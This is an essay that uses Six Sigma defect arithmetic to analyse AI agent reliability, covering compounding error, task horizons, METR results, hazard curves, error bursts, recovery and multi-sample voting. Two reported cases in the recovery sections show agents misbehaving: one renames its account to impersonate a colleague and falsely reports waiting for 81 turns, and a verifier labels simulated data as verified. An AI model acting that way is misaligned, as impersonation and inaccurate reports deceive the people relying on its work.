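If the maker instead tests each machine separately, on fresh labels, and multiplies the three results, the answer is a prediction. It is reliable only if a label that printed well is no more likely than any other to laminate well. An error rate measured on short agent tasks and extrapolated to long ones is the same kind of prediction.

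When yields are high, adding the steps' defect rates gives nearly the same overall defect rate as multiplying their yields. *Rolled Throughput Yield*, a page of Six Sigma training material, gives the example of a process with yields of 98.7, 99.4 and 97.8 percent. Their product, the rolled yield, is 95.9 percent, which is 4.1 points short of 100. The defect rates of 1.3, 0.6 and 2.2 percent also add up to 4.1 percent. The negative natural logarithm of the rolled yield, which the page calls the total defects per unit, is also 0.041.

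One error-prone step can cause more failures than many reliable steps combined. Suppose an agent's run has 99 routine steps, each with 10 defects per million opportunities, and one decision that goes wrong 5 percent of the time. The run succeeds 94.9 percent of the time. Halving the error rate of all 99 routine steps raises that to 95.0 percent, while halving the error rate of the one decision raises it to 97.4 percent. Real agents may well fit this pattern, since the research agents that Wang and colleagues studied went wrong far more often in decision-making than in retrieval.

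Rolled yield is also a stricter measure than the share of good products at the end of the line. iSixSigma's *What is rolled throughput yield?* describes four processes that each fail 15 percent of units on the first pass. The rolled yield is 0.85^4, or 52 percent, although the factory may still ship nearly every unit after repairs. A high final yield with a low rolled yield indicates a lot of rework. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, command-line agents succeeded in 34 percent of runs, but in 71 percent of those successes they had made and repaired at least one error, so their rolled yield was no more than about 10 percent.

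### Steps with the same defect rate

If every step has the same defect rate q, each of the n factors is 1 − q, and

P(success) = (1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − q is very close to −q when q is small. The chance of a clean run therefore depends almost entirely on qn, the expected number of defects in a run. That chance is 99 percent with 0.01 expected defects, 90.5 percent with 0.1, and 37 percent with 1. A task of 100 steps at 1,000 DPMO and a task of 10,000 steps at 10 DPMO both have 0.1 expected defects, so they are equally likely to succeed.

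To use this as a formula for an agent's task success rate, one has to make three assumptions:

- The task needs every step, so a single error anywhere spoils the result.
- Errors are independent and equally likely at every step. An agent that has just made a mistake is no more likely than before to make another.
- The agent never repairs an error.

The formula is too pessimistic if the agent takes steps that the task doesn't need or fixes some of its mistakes. If errors are not independent, it can be wrong in either direction. When errors cluster in a few runs, as with the 25 bad joints on a single circuit board, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts. When the error rate climbs during a long run, a forecast based on short tasks is too optimistic. Agents do repair errors, and their errors do cluster, but the simple case still shows most clearly how quickly small error rates add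 up.

The table uses the conventional defect rates, which include the 1.5-sigma shift.

| Steps | 3 sigma (66,807 DPMO) | 4 sigma (6,210 DPMO) | 5 sigma (233 DPMO) | 6 sigma (3.4 DPMO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.997% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 53.6% | 97.7% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.2% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 9.7% | 96.7% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 3.3% |

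An agent at three sigma per step has even odds of finishing a ten-step task. At four sigma, or more than 99 percent accuracy per step, it has roughly even odds of finishing 100 steps and almost no chance of finishing 1,000. At six sigma, one run in thirty fails at 10,000 steps, and a run of a million steps has 3.4 expected defects and a 3.3 percent chance of none.

In every column, the success rate declines gradually at first and then steeply. It stays above 99 percent until the expected number of defects reaches 0.01, and drops below 1 percent when that number reaches about 4.6. So whatever its error rate, an agent that completes a task 99 percent of the time will complete a task about 460 times longer only 1 percent of the time.

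### The longest task at a given rate

Solving the formula for n gives the longest task an agent can complete with a required success rate s:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ −ln(s) ÷ q

| Required success rate | Longest task at 4 sigma | At 5 sigma | At 6 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 111 steps | 2,974 steps | about 204,000 steps |
| 90% | 16 | 452 | about 31,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 43 | 2,955 |
| 99.9% | none | 4 | 294 |
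| 99.99% | none | none | 29 |

The length of task an agent can handle depends as much on the required success rate as on the error rate. Raising the required success rate from 50 percent to 99 percent divides the feasible length by about 69. This is easy to overlook because researchers often report the length of task an agent can complete half the time. With a Six Sigma error rate per step, an agent has even odds of completing a 204,000-step task, but a customer who wants 99 successes in 100 can give it fewer than 3,000 steps. For 99.99 percent, the limit is 29 steps, which is a short task by current standards.

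Solving for q instead gives the error rate that a task of known length allows:

q = 1 − s^(1/n) ≈ −ln(s) ÷ n

For 99 percent success, a task of 100 steps allows about 100 DPMO, a task of 1,000 steps about 10, and a task of 10,000 steps about 1. The allowed DPMO is roughly 10,000 divided by the number of steps. For 90 percent success the numerator is about 105,000, and for even odds about 693,000. An agent that must complete 10,000-step tasks 99 percent of the time needs an error rate less than a third of the Six Sigma target of 3.4 DPMO, or about 6.3 sigma per step. The Six Sigma target matches a 99 percent requirement at about 3,000 steps, so it is stricter than necessary for shorter tasks and too lax for longer ones.

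### A length bound a thousand times too long

Patel and colleagues give the same inverse formula in their paper on the Six Sigma Agent, a system that has several models vote on each action. They take 3.4 DPMO as the error rate per action and calculate the longest workflow it allows. For 99.99 percent success, the approximation they print gives

(1 − 0.9999) ÷ 0.0000034 ≈ 29.4 actions

The paper reports 29,400. For 99.9 percent it reports 294,000, where the formula gives 294. Both figures are a thousand times too high, and would be correct for an error rate of 3.4 per billion.

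The paper concludes from these figures that Six Sigma reliability per action permits "arbitrarily complex workflows". At the claimed error rate, its 29,400-action workflow would succeed 90.5 percent of the time, not 99.99 percent, and its 294,000-action workflow would succeed 37 percent of the time, not 99.9 percent. Earlier, the paper calls the same 90.5 percent success rate unacceptable for business use, for a model running 100-step workflows with 99.9 percent accuracy per step.

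The conclusion would be wrong even without the slip, because under this formula any fixed error rate above zero limits the length of task a system can complete reliably. Patel and colleagues tested their system on workflows of six to eight actions, and at 3.4 DPMO only about 27 in a million eight-action workflows would fail. The slip therefore affects their extrapolation to long tasks, where a buyer would most want such a low rate, but not their reported results. They concede that workflows of more than 1,000 actions may need a further level of decomposition.

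### What a small gain per step is worth

The length of task an agent can feasibly complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has even odds of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.5 percent accuracy has even odds of completing a 138-step task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made this the basis of an argument about progress in AI. They write p for the accuracy of a single step, which is 1 − q, and define the horizon as the task length at which the success rate drops to s:

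H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For even odds and high accuracy this is about ln 2 ÷ (1 − p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate. They then differentiate the formula to find what a small improvement in accuracy, Δp, adds to the horizon:

ΔH ≈ ln 2 ÷ (1 − p)² × Δp

Because of the square in the denominator, the same gain in percentage points lengthens the horizon far more for an agent that is already accurate. A gain of 0.1 points adds less than a tenth of a step at 90 percent accuracy, about 8 steps at 99 percent, and about 346 steps at 99.8 percent.

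Sinha and colleagues also ask how fast per-step accuracy must rise for the horizon to keep doubling. If the agent starts with a 50 percent chance of getting a single step right, it needs an accuracy of 2^(−1/2^t) after t doublings. Its accuracy must therefore rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent over the first four doublings. The feasible task grows from one step to 16 over the same period, but a chart of accuracy can make progress look as if it is running out, because the gains shrink from 21 points to 13, then 8, then 4.

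Sinha and colleagues connect this with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In the results they cite, the length of task that models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. (METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.) Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't, and that further spending on larger models may be worthwhile even when accuracy per step barely improves.

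Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99.8 to 99.9 percent halves its error rate, which may be a substantial achievement even though the success rate barely changes. Each further doubling of the task length it can handle requires roughly another halving of the error rate. The formula correctly converts an error rate into a task length, but it can't predict how fast the error rate will fall or how hard the next halving will be.

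It can also be run backwards on their results. In one experiment, they gave models a dictionary of words with a number attached to each, then a list of words whose numbers the model had to look up and add. One look-up and addition counts as a step. They searched for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time in a single turn:

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied DPMO per step | Sigma level |
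|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | about 100 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 520 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1,860 | 4.4 |

If the three assumptions held, GPT-5 could complete only about 98 steps with a 99 percent chance of success. The implied rates are rough, because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 samples for each leading model. They also leave out any errors a model caught before answering. The task is much simpler than agent work, since the model gets the plan and all the facts it needs. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

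### Doomed or within reach

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known pessimistic use of the formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). He applied it to autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it. He pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. On his slide, he called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

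LeCun's argument depends on the value of e, which he doesn't give. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct answer falls to 50 percent after about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1 percent per token, and after about 700 if it is 0.1 percent. At either rate, a long answer would have almost no chance of being fully correct. At 3.4 errors per million tokens, the chance wouldn't fall to 50 percent until about 204,000 tokens, which is longer than many novels. Exponential decay means the chance of success eventually approaches zero, but the error rate determines whether that happens within the length of a useful task.

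LeCun has acknowledged that the formula assumes independent errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself. LeCun showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, and his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

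A more basic objection is that a model can correct its own mistakes. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model reasoning aloud can write down a wrong estimate, then revise it and finish with the right answer. The probability of error rises and then falls in such a case, so it does not simply accumulate.

LeCun's tree can answer this objection. If the model can still reach a correct answer after writing the wrong estimate, then by definition that token never left the tree. This means e covers only mistakes from which no correct answer can follow, and it could be far smaller than the rate of visible slips. The formula survives the objection, but counting a model's mistakes doesn't give the value of e.

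His argument is also narrower than people who apply it to agents may assume. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he distinguished pure language models from systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again differs at least as much from a model that writes an answer straight through. Asked in the same interview for the limitations of language models, he named the difficulty of predicting noisy data in full detail, the lack of a world model for planning, and the cost of training a model on every kind of question, but not compounding error.

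Patel and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that companies should add redundancy instead of waiting for better models. They calculate that 99 percent accuracy per step leaves a 37 percent chance of success at 100 steps and 0.004 percent at 1,000. LeCun uses the formula to call for a new kind of model, and Sinha and colleagues use it to defend spending on larger models. Since all three start from the same equation, they must disagree about how far the error rate can fall, what it costs to lower it, or whether the equation's assumptions hold.

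Researchers haven't settled whether any formula of this kind can predict reliability on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict it.

Miranda proposes testing the compounding formula by comparing it with a model that allows for recovery, to see which better fits success rates at different task lengths. In the recovery model, a run that is on track goes off track with probability q at each step, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. Over a long run, the chance of being on track settles at r ÷ (q + r) instead of falling to zero. With q at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, it settles at about 95 percent. The compounding formula with the same q gives 37 percent at 100 steps and almost zero at 1,000.

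A recovery rate of 20 percent is only an illustration, and it assumes the same rate for every kind of error. An agent can rewrite a faulty function after a test fails, but it usually can't recall an email sent to the wrong customer. If one step in 10,000 contains a mistake that can't be undone, the compounding formula applies to those mistakes, and they alone reduce the chance of success to 50 percent after about 6,900 steps.

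## Errors that cluster and errors that are repaired

The compounding formula, (1 − q)^n, assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repairs. Measurements of real agents contradict all three assumptions. Some departures make long tasks harder than the formula predicts and others make them easier, so the net effect differs between studies.

### The error rate during a run

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine language models on synthetic tasks of exactly known length, producing 10,664 trajectories. Most of the models were small or already old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In three of the four kinds of task, the model receives a stream of instructions and has to track several account balances, one variable among distractors, or a piece of text it is editing. In the fourth, ToolQA, the model works as an agent and follows a hidden chain of nodes. It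 can find the next node only by calling a tool to inspect the current one.

Mittal compared three curves to see which best described how success fell with length in each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The curves were a geometric decline, as in the compounding formula, a straight line, and a threshold, where success holds steady up to some length and then collapses. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations.

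That is fair evidence for the general shape, but a curve can fit better than two alternatives without fitting well. If the formula held, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87 percent of ToolQA runs with 8 steps, so it should have completed about 76 percent of those with 16, but it completed only 13 percent. The ToolQA success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

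The evidence on whether the error rate stays constant is less clear. Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed becomes more likely to fail at the next step as the run continues. But Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from a first error, which tended to come about a third of the way through. If a wrong balance at step 5 makes the balance at step 6 wrong too, the share of wrong steps grows during a run even when the chance of a first error stays constant.

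One set of figures in the study is inconsistent. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and uses the geometric law to project 42 percent success on 8-step tasks and 24 percent on 100-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, or 2 percent, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No other single rate would produce both projections, because 42 percent at 8 steps implies an error rate of about 10 percent per step, and 24 percent at 100 steps implies 1.4 percent.

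Mittal may have averaged the separate curves of many models and tasks. If a quarter of the combinations almost never failed a step, they would keep the average up at 100 steps even if all the others had fallen to zero. In that case the projections wouldn't describe any particular agent, and a company shouldn't use them to plan for one.

### Faster or slower than compounding

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by the time a person would need. Ten open models attempted the tasks in 23,392 runs. The researchers conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts.

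The paper's leading example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8 percent of the short tasks (up to five minutes). The paper assumes that a long task (30 minutes to two hours) has about four times as many steps, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758^4 = 33.0 percent on long tasks. The model completed only 22.2 percent of them.

But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. For all ten, it predicts an average of 45.6 percent, and the actual average was 50.5 percent. The calculation assumes that a long task is four times as long as a short one, which is a guess. By human time, it is at least six times as long, and with a factor of six all ten models did better than predicted.

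The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, though. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The average success rate was slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1 percent) than on long ones (50.5 percent), which no compounding formula can produce. The study therefore doesn't show whether agents do better or worse than the formula predicts, because the number of steps, n, is unknown.

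The researchers also report that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first subtask in 1 percent of runs on short tasks and 25 percent on very long ones. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another. But few steps come before the first subtask is completed, so a simpler explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the start.

### Models that see their own mistakes

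Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether errors lead to more errors. In the many-turn version of their word-and-number task, a model gets one word per turn, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so a mistake at turn 5 doesn't automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, was nearly perfect on the first turn when answering without written reasoning, but by turn 15 its chance of an error-free run was below 50%.

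Accuracy may fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect, while smaller ones got worse. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models.

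Sinha and colleagues found that a language model is more likely to make mistakes when its context already contains some, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to training, which teaches the model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. The evidence for a causal effect is good because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, whereas in ordinary trajectories a hard task can cause both early and late errors.

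Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them than in the main experiment, but it may not be gone. In this task a model can ignore its old totals and add up the whole list again, but an agent that has already edited forty files can't start over at every turn.

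Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. Mittal, however, found that success fell faster with length when the model saw only a carried-over state and a window of recent turns. Both results could be right, because trimming the history removes an agent's mistakes along with information it needs.

### Errors in bursts

If one error makes the next more likely, errors come in bursts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites two examples from earlier studies. When GPT-4 edited code through the program SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. In a comparison of repeated runs, a tool call that strayed from the standard path for a task raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also stray. The figures for edits may partly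 reflect hard files, on which every edit is likely to fail. The comparison of tool calls is stronger evidence because it holds the model and the task fixed.

Miranda's recovery model, with its on-track and off-track states, can also describe bursts. If an agent errs with probability p₁ after a correct step and with a higher probability p₂ after a wrong one, the share of wrong steps settles at

p₁ ÷ (p₁ + 1 − p₂)

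Suppose 1 percent of all steps are wrong and p₂ is 80 percent, so that a burst lasts five steps on average. Then p₁ is only about 0.2 percent. Compare this agent with one whose errors are independent:

| Length of run | Error-free runs, independent errors | Error-free runs, errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | 81% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 13% |

Both agents have 10,000 DPMO, but the one with bursts has its errors concentrated in fewer runs.

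Khanal and colleagues claim the reverse, that correlation between errors makes failure exponentially more likely. This is wrong for a given error rate, but it can be right if the correlation adds errors, as self-conditioning does. If an agent's p₂ rises while its p₁ stays the same, it has as many error-free runs as before, but each first mistake leads to more mistakes. Its DPMO goes up, so the compounding formula wrongly predicts fewer error-free runs.

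Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared two kinds of model with real bursts of error in τ-bench Retail, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent works with a shop's database. At each step they measured how far the state of the world implied by the agent's log differed from the true state, and they defined a burst as an unbroken series of steps on which the difference exceeded a threshold. A model with independent errors at the same average rate produced too little clustering and too few large bursts. A two-state model, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the last step was wrong, came closer to the real data.

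The length of a burst depends on the task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents quickly abandoned wrong beliefs about their surroundings, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Song and Cai also found that the largest bursts in the retail tasks were smaller than a pure power law would predict.

Some errors cluster. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Counted per turn, this is more than 80 defects, but a manager who wants to prevent a repeat has only one or two decisions to fix.

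### Runs that recover

The two-state model treats all errors alike, but a customer cares whether the agent fixes an error before it ruins the result. Wang, Wen and colleagues use a model with three states. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one but could still succeed, and failed if nothing can save it. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
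- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

The table illustrates the model with invented values of q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps. It compares an agent that never recovers with one that repairs a contaminated run with probability 0.25 at each step.

| After 100 steps | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery (r = 0.25) |
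|---|---|---|
| Never had an error | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Clean at the end | 4.8% | 58.0% |
| Contaminated, not yet failed | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Failed | 89.0% | 36.1% |

Both agents make a first error equally often but differ in what happens afterwards. At each step, a contaminated run of the second agent is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so five out of six contaminated runs eventually recover. Of the agent's 30,000 errors per million steps, about 5,000 are therefore fatal. As long as contaminated periods are short, the rate of fatal errors is approximately q × b ÷ (b + r), where q is the rate of first errors per step, and b and r are the chances that a contaminated run fails or recovers at each step.

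Repair could in principle bring an error-prone agent to the Six Sigma rate of 3.4 fatal errors per million steps, but an agent that makes 30,000 errors per million steps would have to repair all but about 1 in 8,800 of them.

First-pass yield, like rolled throughput yield, counts a unit as lost if it needed any rework, while final yield counts it as good if it works when it leaves the factory. Both agents in the table have a first-pass yield of 4.8 percent, but their final yields, taken as the share of runs that end with no errors left, are 4.8 and 58 percent.

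An agent's task success rate resembles final yield because it is measured on the finished work and does not count mistakes the agent fixed along the way. Wang, Feng and colleagues found at least one error span in 36.9 percent of the successful research runs they labelled. Counting every error in a trajectory and putting that rate into the compounding formula therefore estimates first-pass yield, which may be far lower than the task success rate.

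First-pass yield is still worth recording because rework takes time and tokens. Smith also found at Motorola that repaired products failed more often in use, and the same may well apply to agents' work. An agent that has found and fixed three bugs in a program has probably left others.

### How often agents recover

The recovery rate matters a great deal in this model, but researchers know little about its value. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, or 72 percent, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, and in 19 others an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

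A deviation was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs. The agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, and soon it was looping again.

The sample contains only failed runs, which makes recovery look hopeless. It leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. Repaired errors were common in the successful command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. A fair estimate of the recovery rate needs both failed and successful runs, with every error counted whether or not it did any damage. The records also come from a language model that followed a written protocol, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have not yet measured how well people agree with it.

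Some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at recovering from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares transcripts of failed runs by older and newer models. It reports that the newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake, while the older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed.

Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough for recovery in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. Using a single r for all errors is therefore a large simplification.

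### A half-life in human time

Counting errors and repairs step by step is laborious, and the number of steps varies between agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, found that a very simple model explained METR's results on research and engineering tasks well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time.

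Under this model, an agent with even odds of completing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5 percent chance at three hours. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t ÷ T)

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of the paper, compares an agent's risk of failure to radioactive decay. An atom that has already lasted a long time is no closer to decaying than a new one, and an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first. Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and an error the agent recovers from doesn't count as a failure.

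The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. METR calls T the 50 percent time horizon, and it also estimates an 80 percent horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives

t ÷ T = log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32

so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent one, or about a third. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, not three times. METR's estimates for two later models also fall short of the prediction:

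| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Ratio of estimated horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The Claude Mythos Preview row is the less certain of the two, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But a longer 50 percent horizon would only make the ratio smaller. Both models are much less dependable on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

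Later work replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P(success) = exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an analysis by Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. In the models' range, the 80 percent horizon is between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50 percent horizon, which agrees with METR's factor of four to six. Claude Opus 4.5 would need a κ of about 0.48, which is below that range.

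Ord accepted the result, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he says that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. They do better than his first, constant-rate model suggests on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter tasks. This is bad news for anyone who wants very high reliability, because they have to stay with short tasks.

### What a falling hazard may hide

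*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the falling hazard in METR's curves can't be read as a fact about single runs, because the curves combine how the hazard changes within a task with how tasks differ from each other. Reading it that way, for instance as an agent improving after a shaky start, would also seem to contradict the evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Ord had noted this limitation of the curves in a footnote to his first paper.

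Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about 3 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.22, whereas a single constant hazard would give 0.32. The combined hazard drops by a factor of about six, from about 0.37 per hour for very short tasks to about 0.06 for six-hour tasks, because nearly all the runs that survive that long are on easy tasks. The hazard on each task stays constant.

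There is good evidence that agents' failures concentrate in particular tasks. Khanal and colleagues quote an earlier result from τ-bench, where GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed on all eight attempts at a task only 2 percent of the time, but it did so 25 percent of the time. It succeeded nearly every time on some tasks, so its success rate on others must have been well below 61 percent.

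Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, as the full title of *Within-task hazards of AI agents* suggests. A researcher with one run per task can't tell an agent that fails half its runs on every task from one that always fails on half the tasks, but many runs per task make the difference obvious. The failure times across runs of one task also show whether the hazard on that task rises or falls.

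METR's way of fitting the data could account for part of the gap too. METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S shape, to success against the logarithm of human task time. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 80 percent, whether or not the agent actually succeeded on 80 percent of tasks of that length. The curve has a single slope for all the tasks, so it flattens if the agent fails a few very short tasks because the instructions are unclear, or passes a few very long ones that happen to suit it. A flatter curve lowers the 80 percent horizon, even if the 50 percent horizon hardly moves.

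A logistic curve also can't exactly match a constant hazard. Suppose it were fitted to perfect constant-hazard data from tasks shorter than the half-life. The ratio between the two horizons would then be roughly 0.25 to 0.37, depending on task length. So the choice of curve could explain a fourfold gap, but not the tenfold gap for Claude Opus 4.5. Mixed difficulty seems the more likely main cause, though a real decline within tasks may contribute.

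### From 80 percent to a few failures per million

Which explanation is right matters little to a customer who is satisfied with 50 or 80 percent success, but it matters a great deal to one who wants a few failures per million, because the explanations lead to different curves and nobody has measured agents anywhere near that rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports having too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95 percent success.

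The next table extends three curves for Claude Opus 4.5 to higher success rates. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through both of METR's estimates for the model. The constant-hazard curve passes through only the 50 percent horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 27 min |
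| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 99.99966% (3.4 failures per million) | 0.09 seconds | 8 microseconds | 0.14 microseconds |

The bottom row is unrealistic, since nobody gives an agent a task that takes a person eight microseconds. The logistic and Weibull curves, which agree exactly at 50 and 80 percent, also differ there by a factor of more than 50, and the constant-hazard figure is more than 600,000 times the Weibull figure. Wheeler's curves for factory data disagreed in the tail in the same way.

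All three curves also assume that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter, but agents can fail for reasons unrelated to task length. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 runs in one part of a public collection of failures. If such a fault spoils even one run in a thousand, the failure rate can't fall below 1,000 per million, almost 300 times the Six Sigma rate, however short the task. A researcher can't detect this minimum from METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons alone.

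## Reaching a few defects per million by splitting tasks and voting

On Sinha and colleagues' word-and-number task, GPT-5 made roughly 100 errors per million steps. That is about thirty times the Six Sigma rate, and agents doing realistic work have much higher error rates. Two groups say they have reached the Six Sigma rate with existing models. They split a task into small steps, ask for several answers to each step, and accept the answer that wins a vote.

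The basic arithmetic is encouraging. If a model gets 1 percent of steps wrong and its errors are independent, a majority of three samples is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three samples therefore cut the rate from 10,000 DPMO to about 300, five to about 10, and seven to about 0.3. On these assumptions, a company could reach a Six Sigma error rate with seven calls per step to a cheap model. But if the samples always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the rate at 10,000 DPMO.

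### A race between answers

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system they built at Cognizant AI Lab and tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

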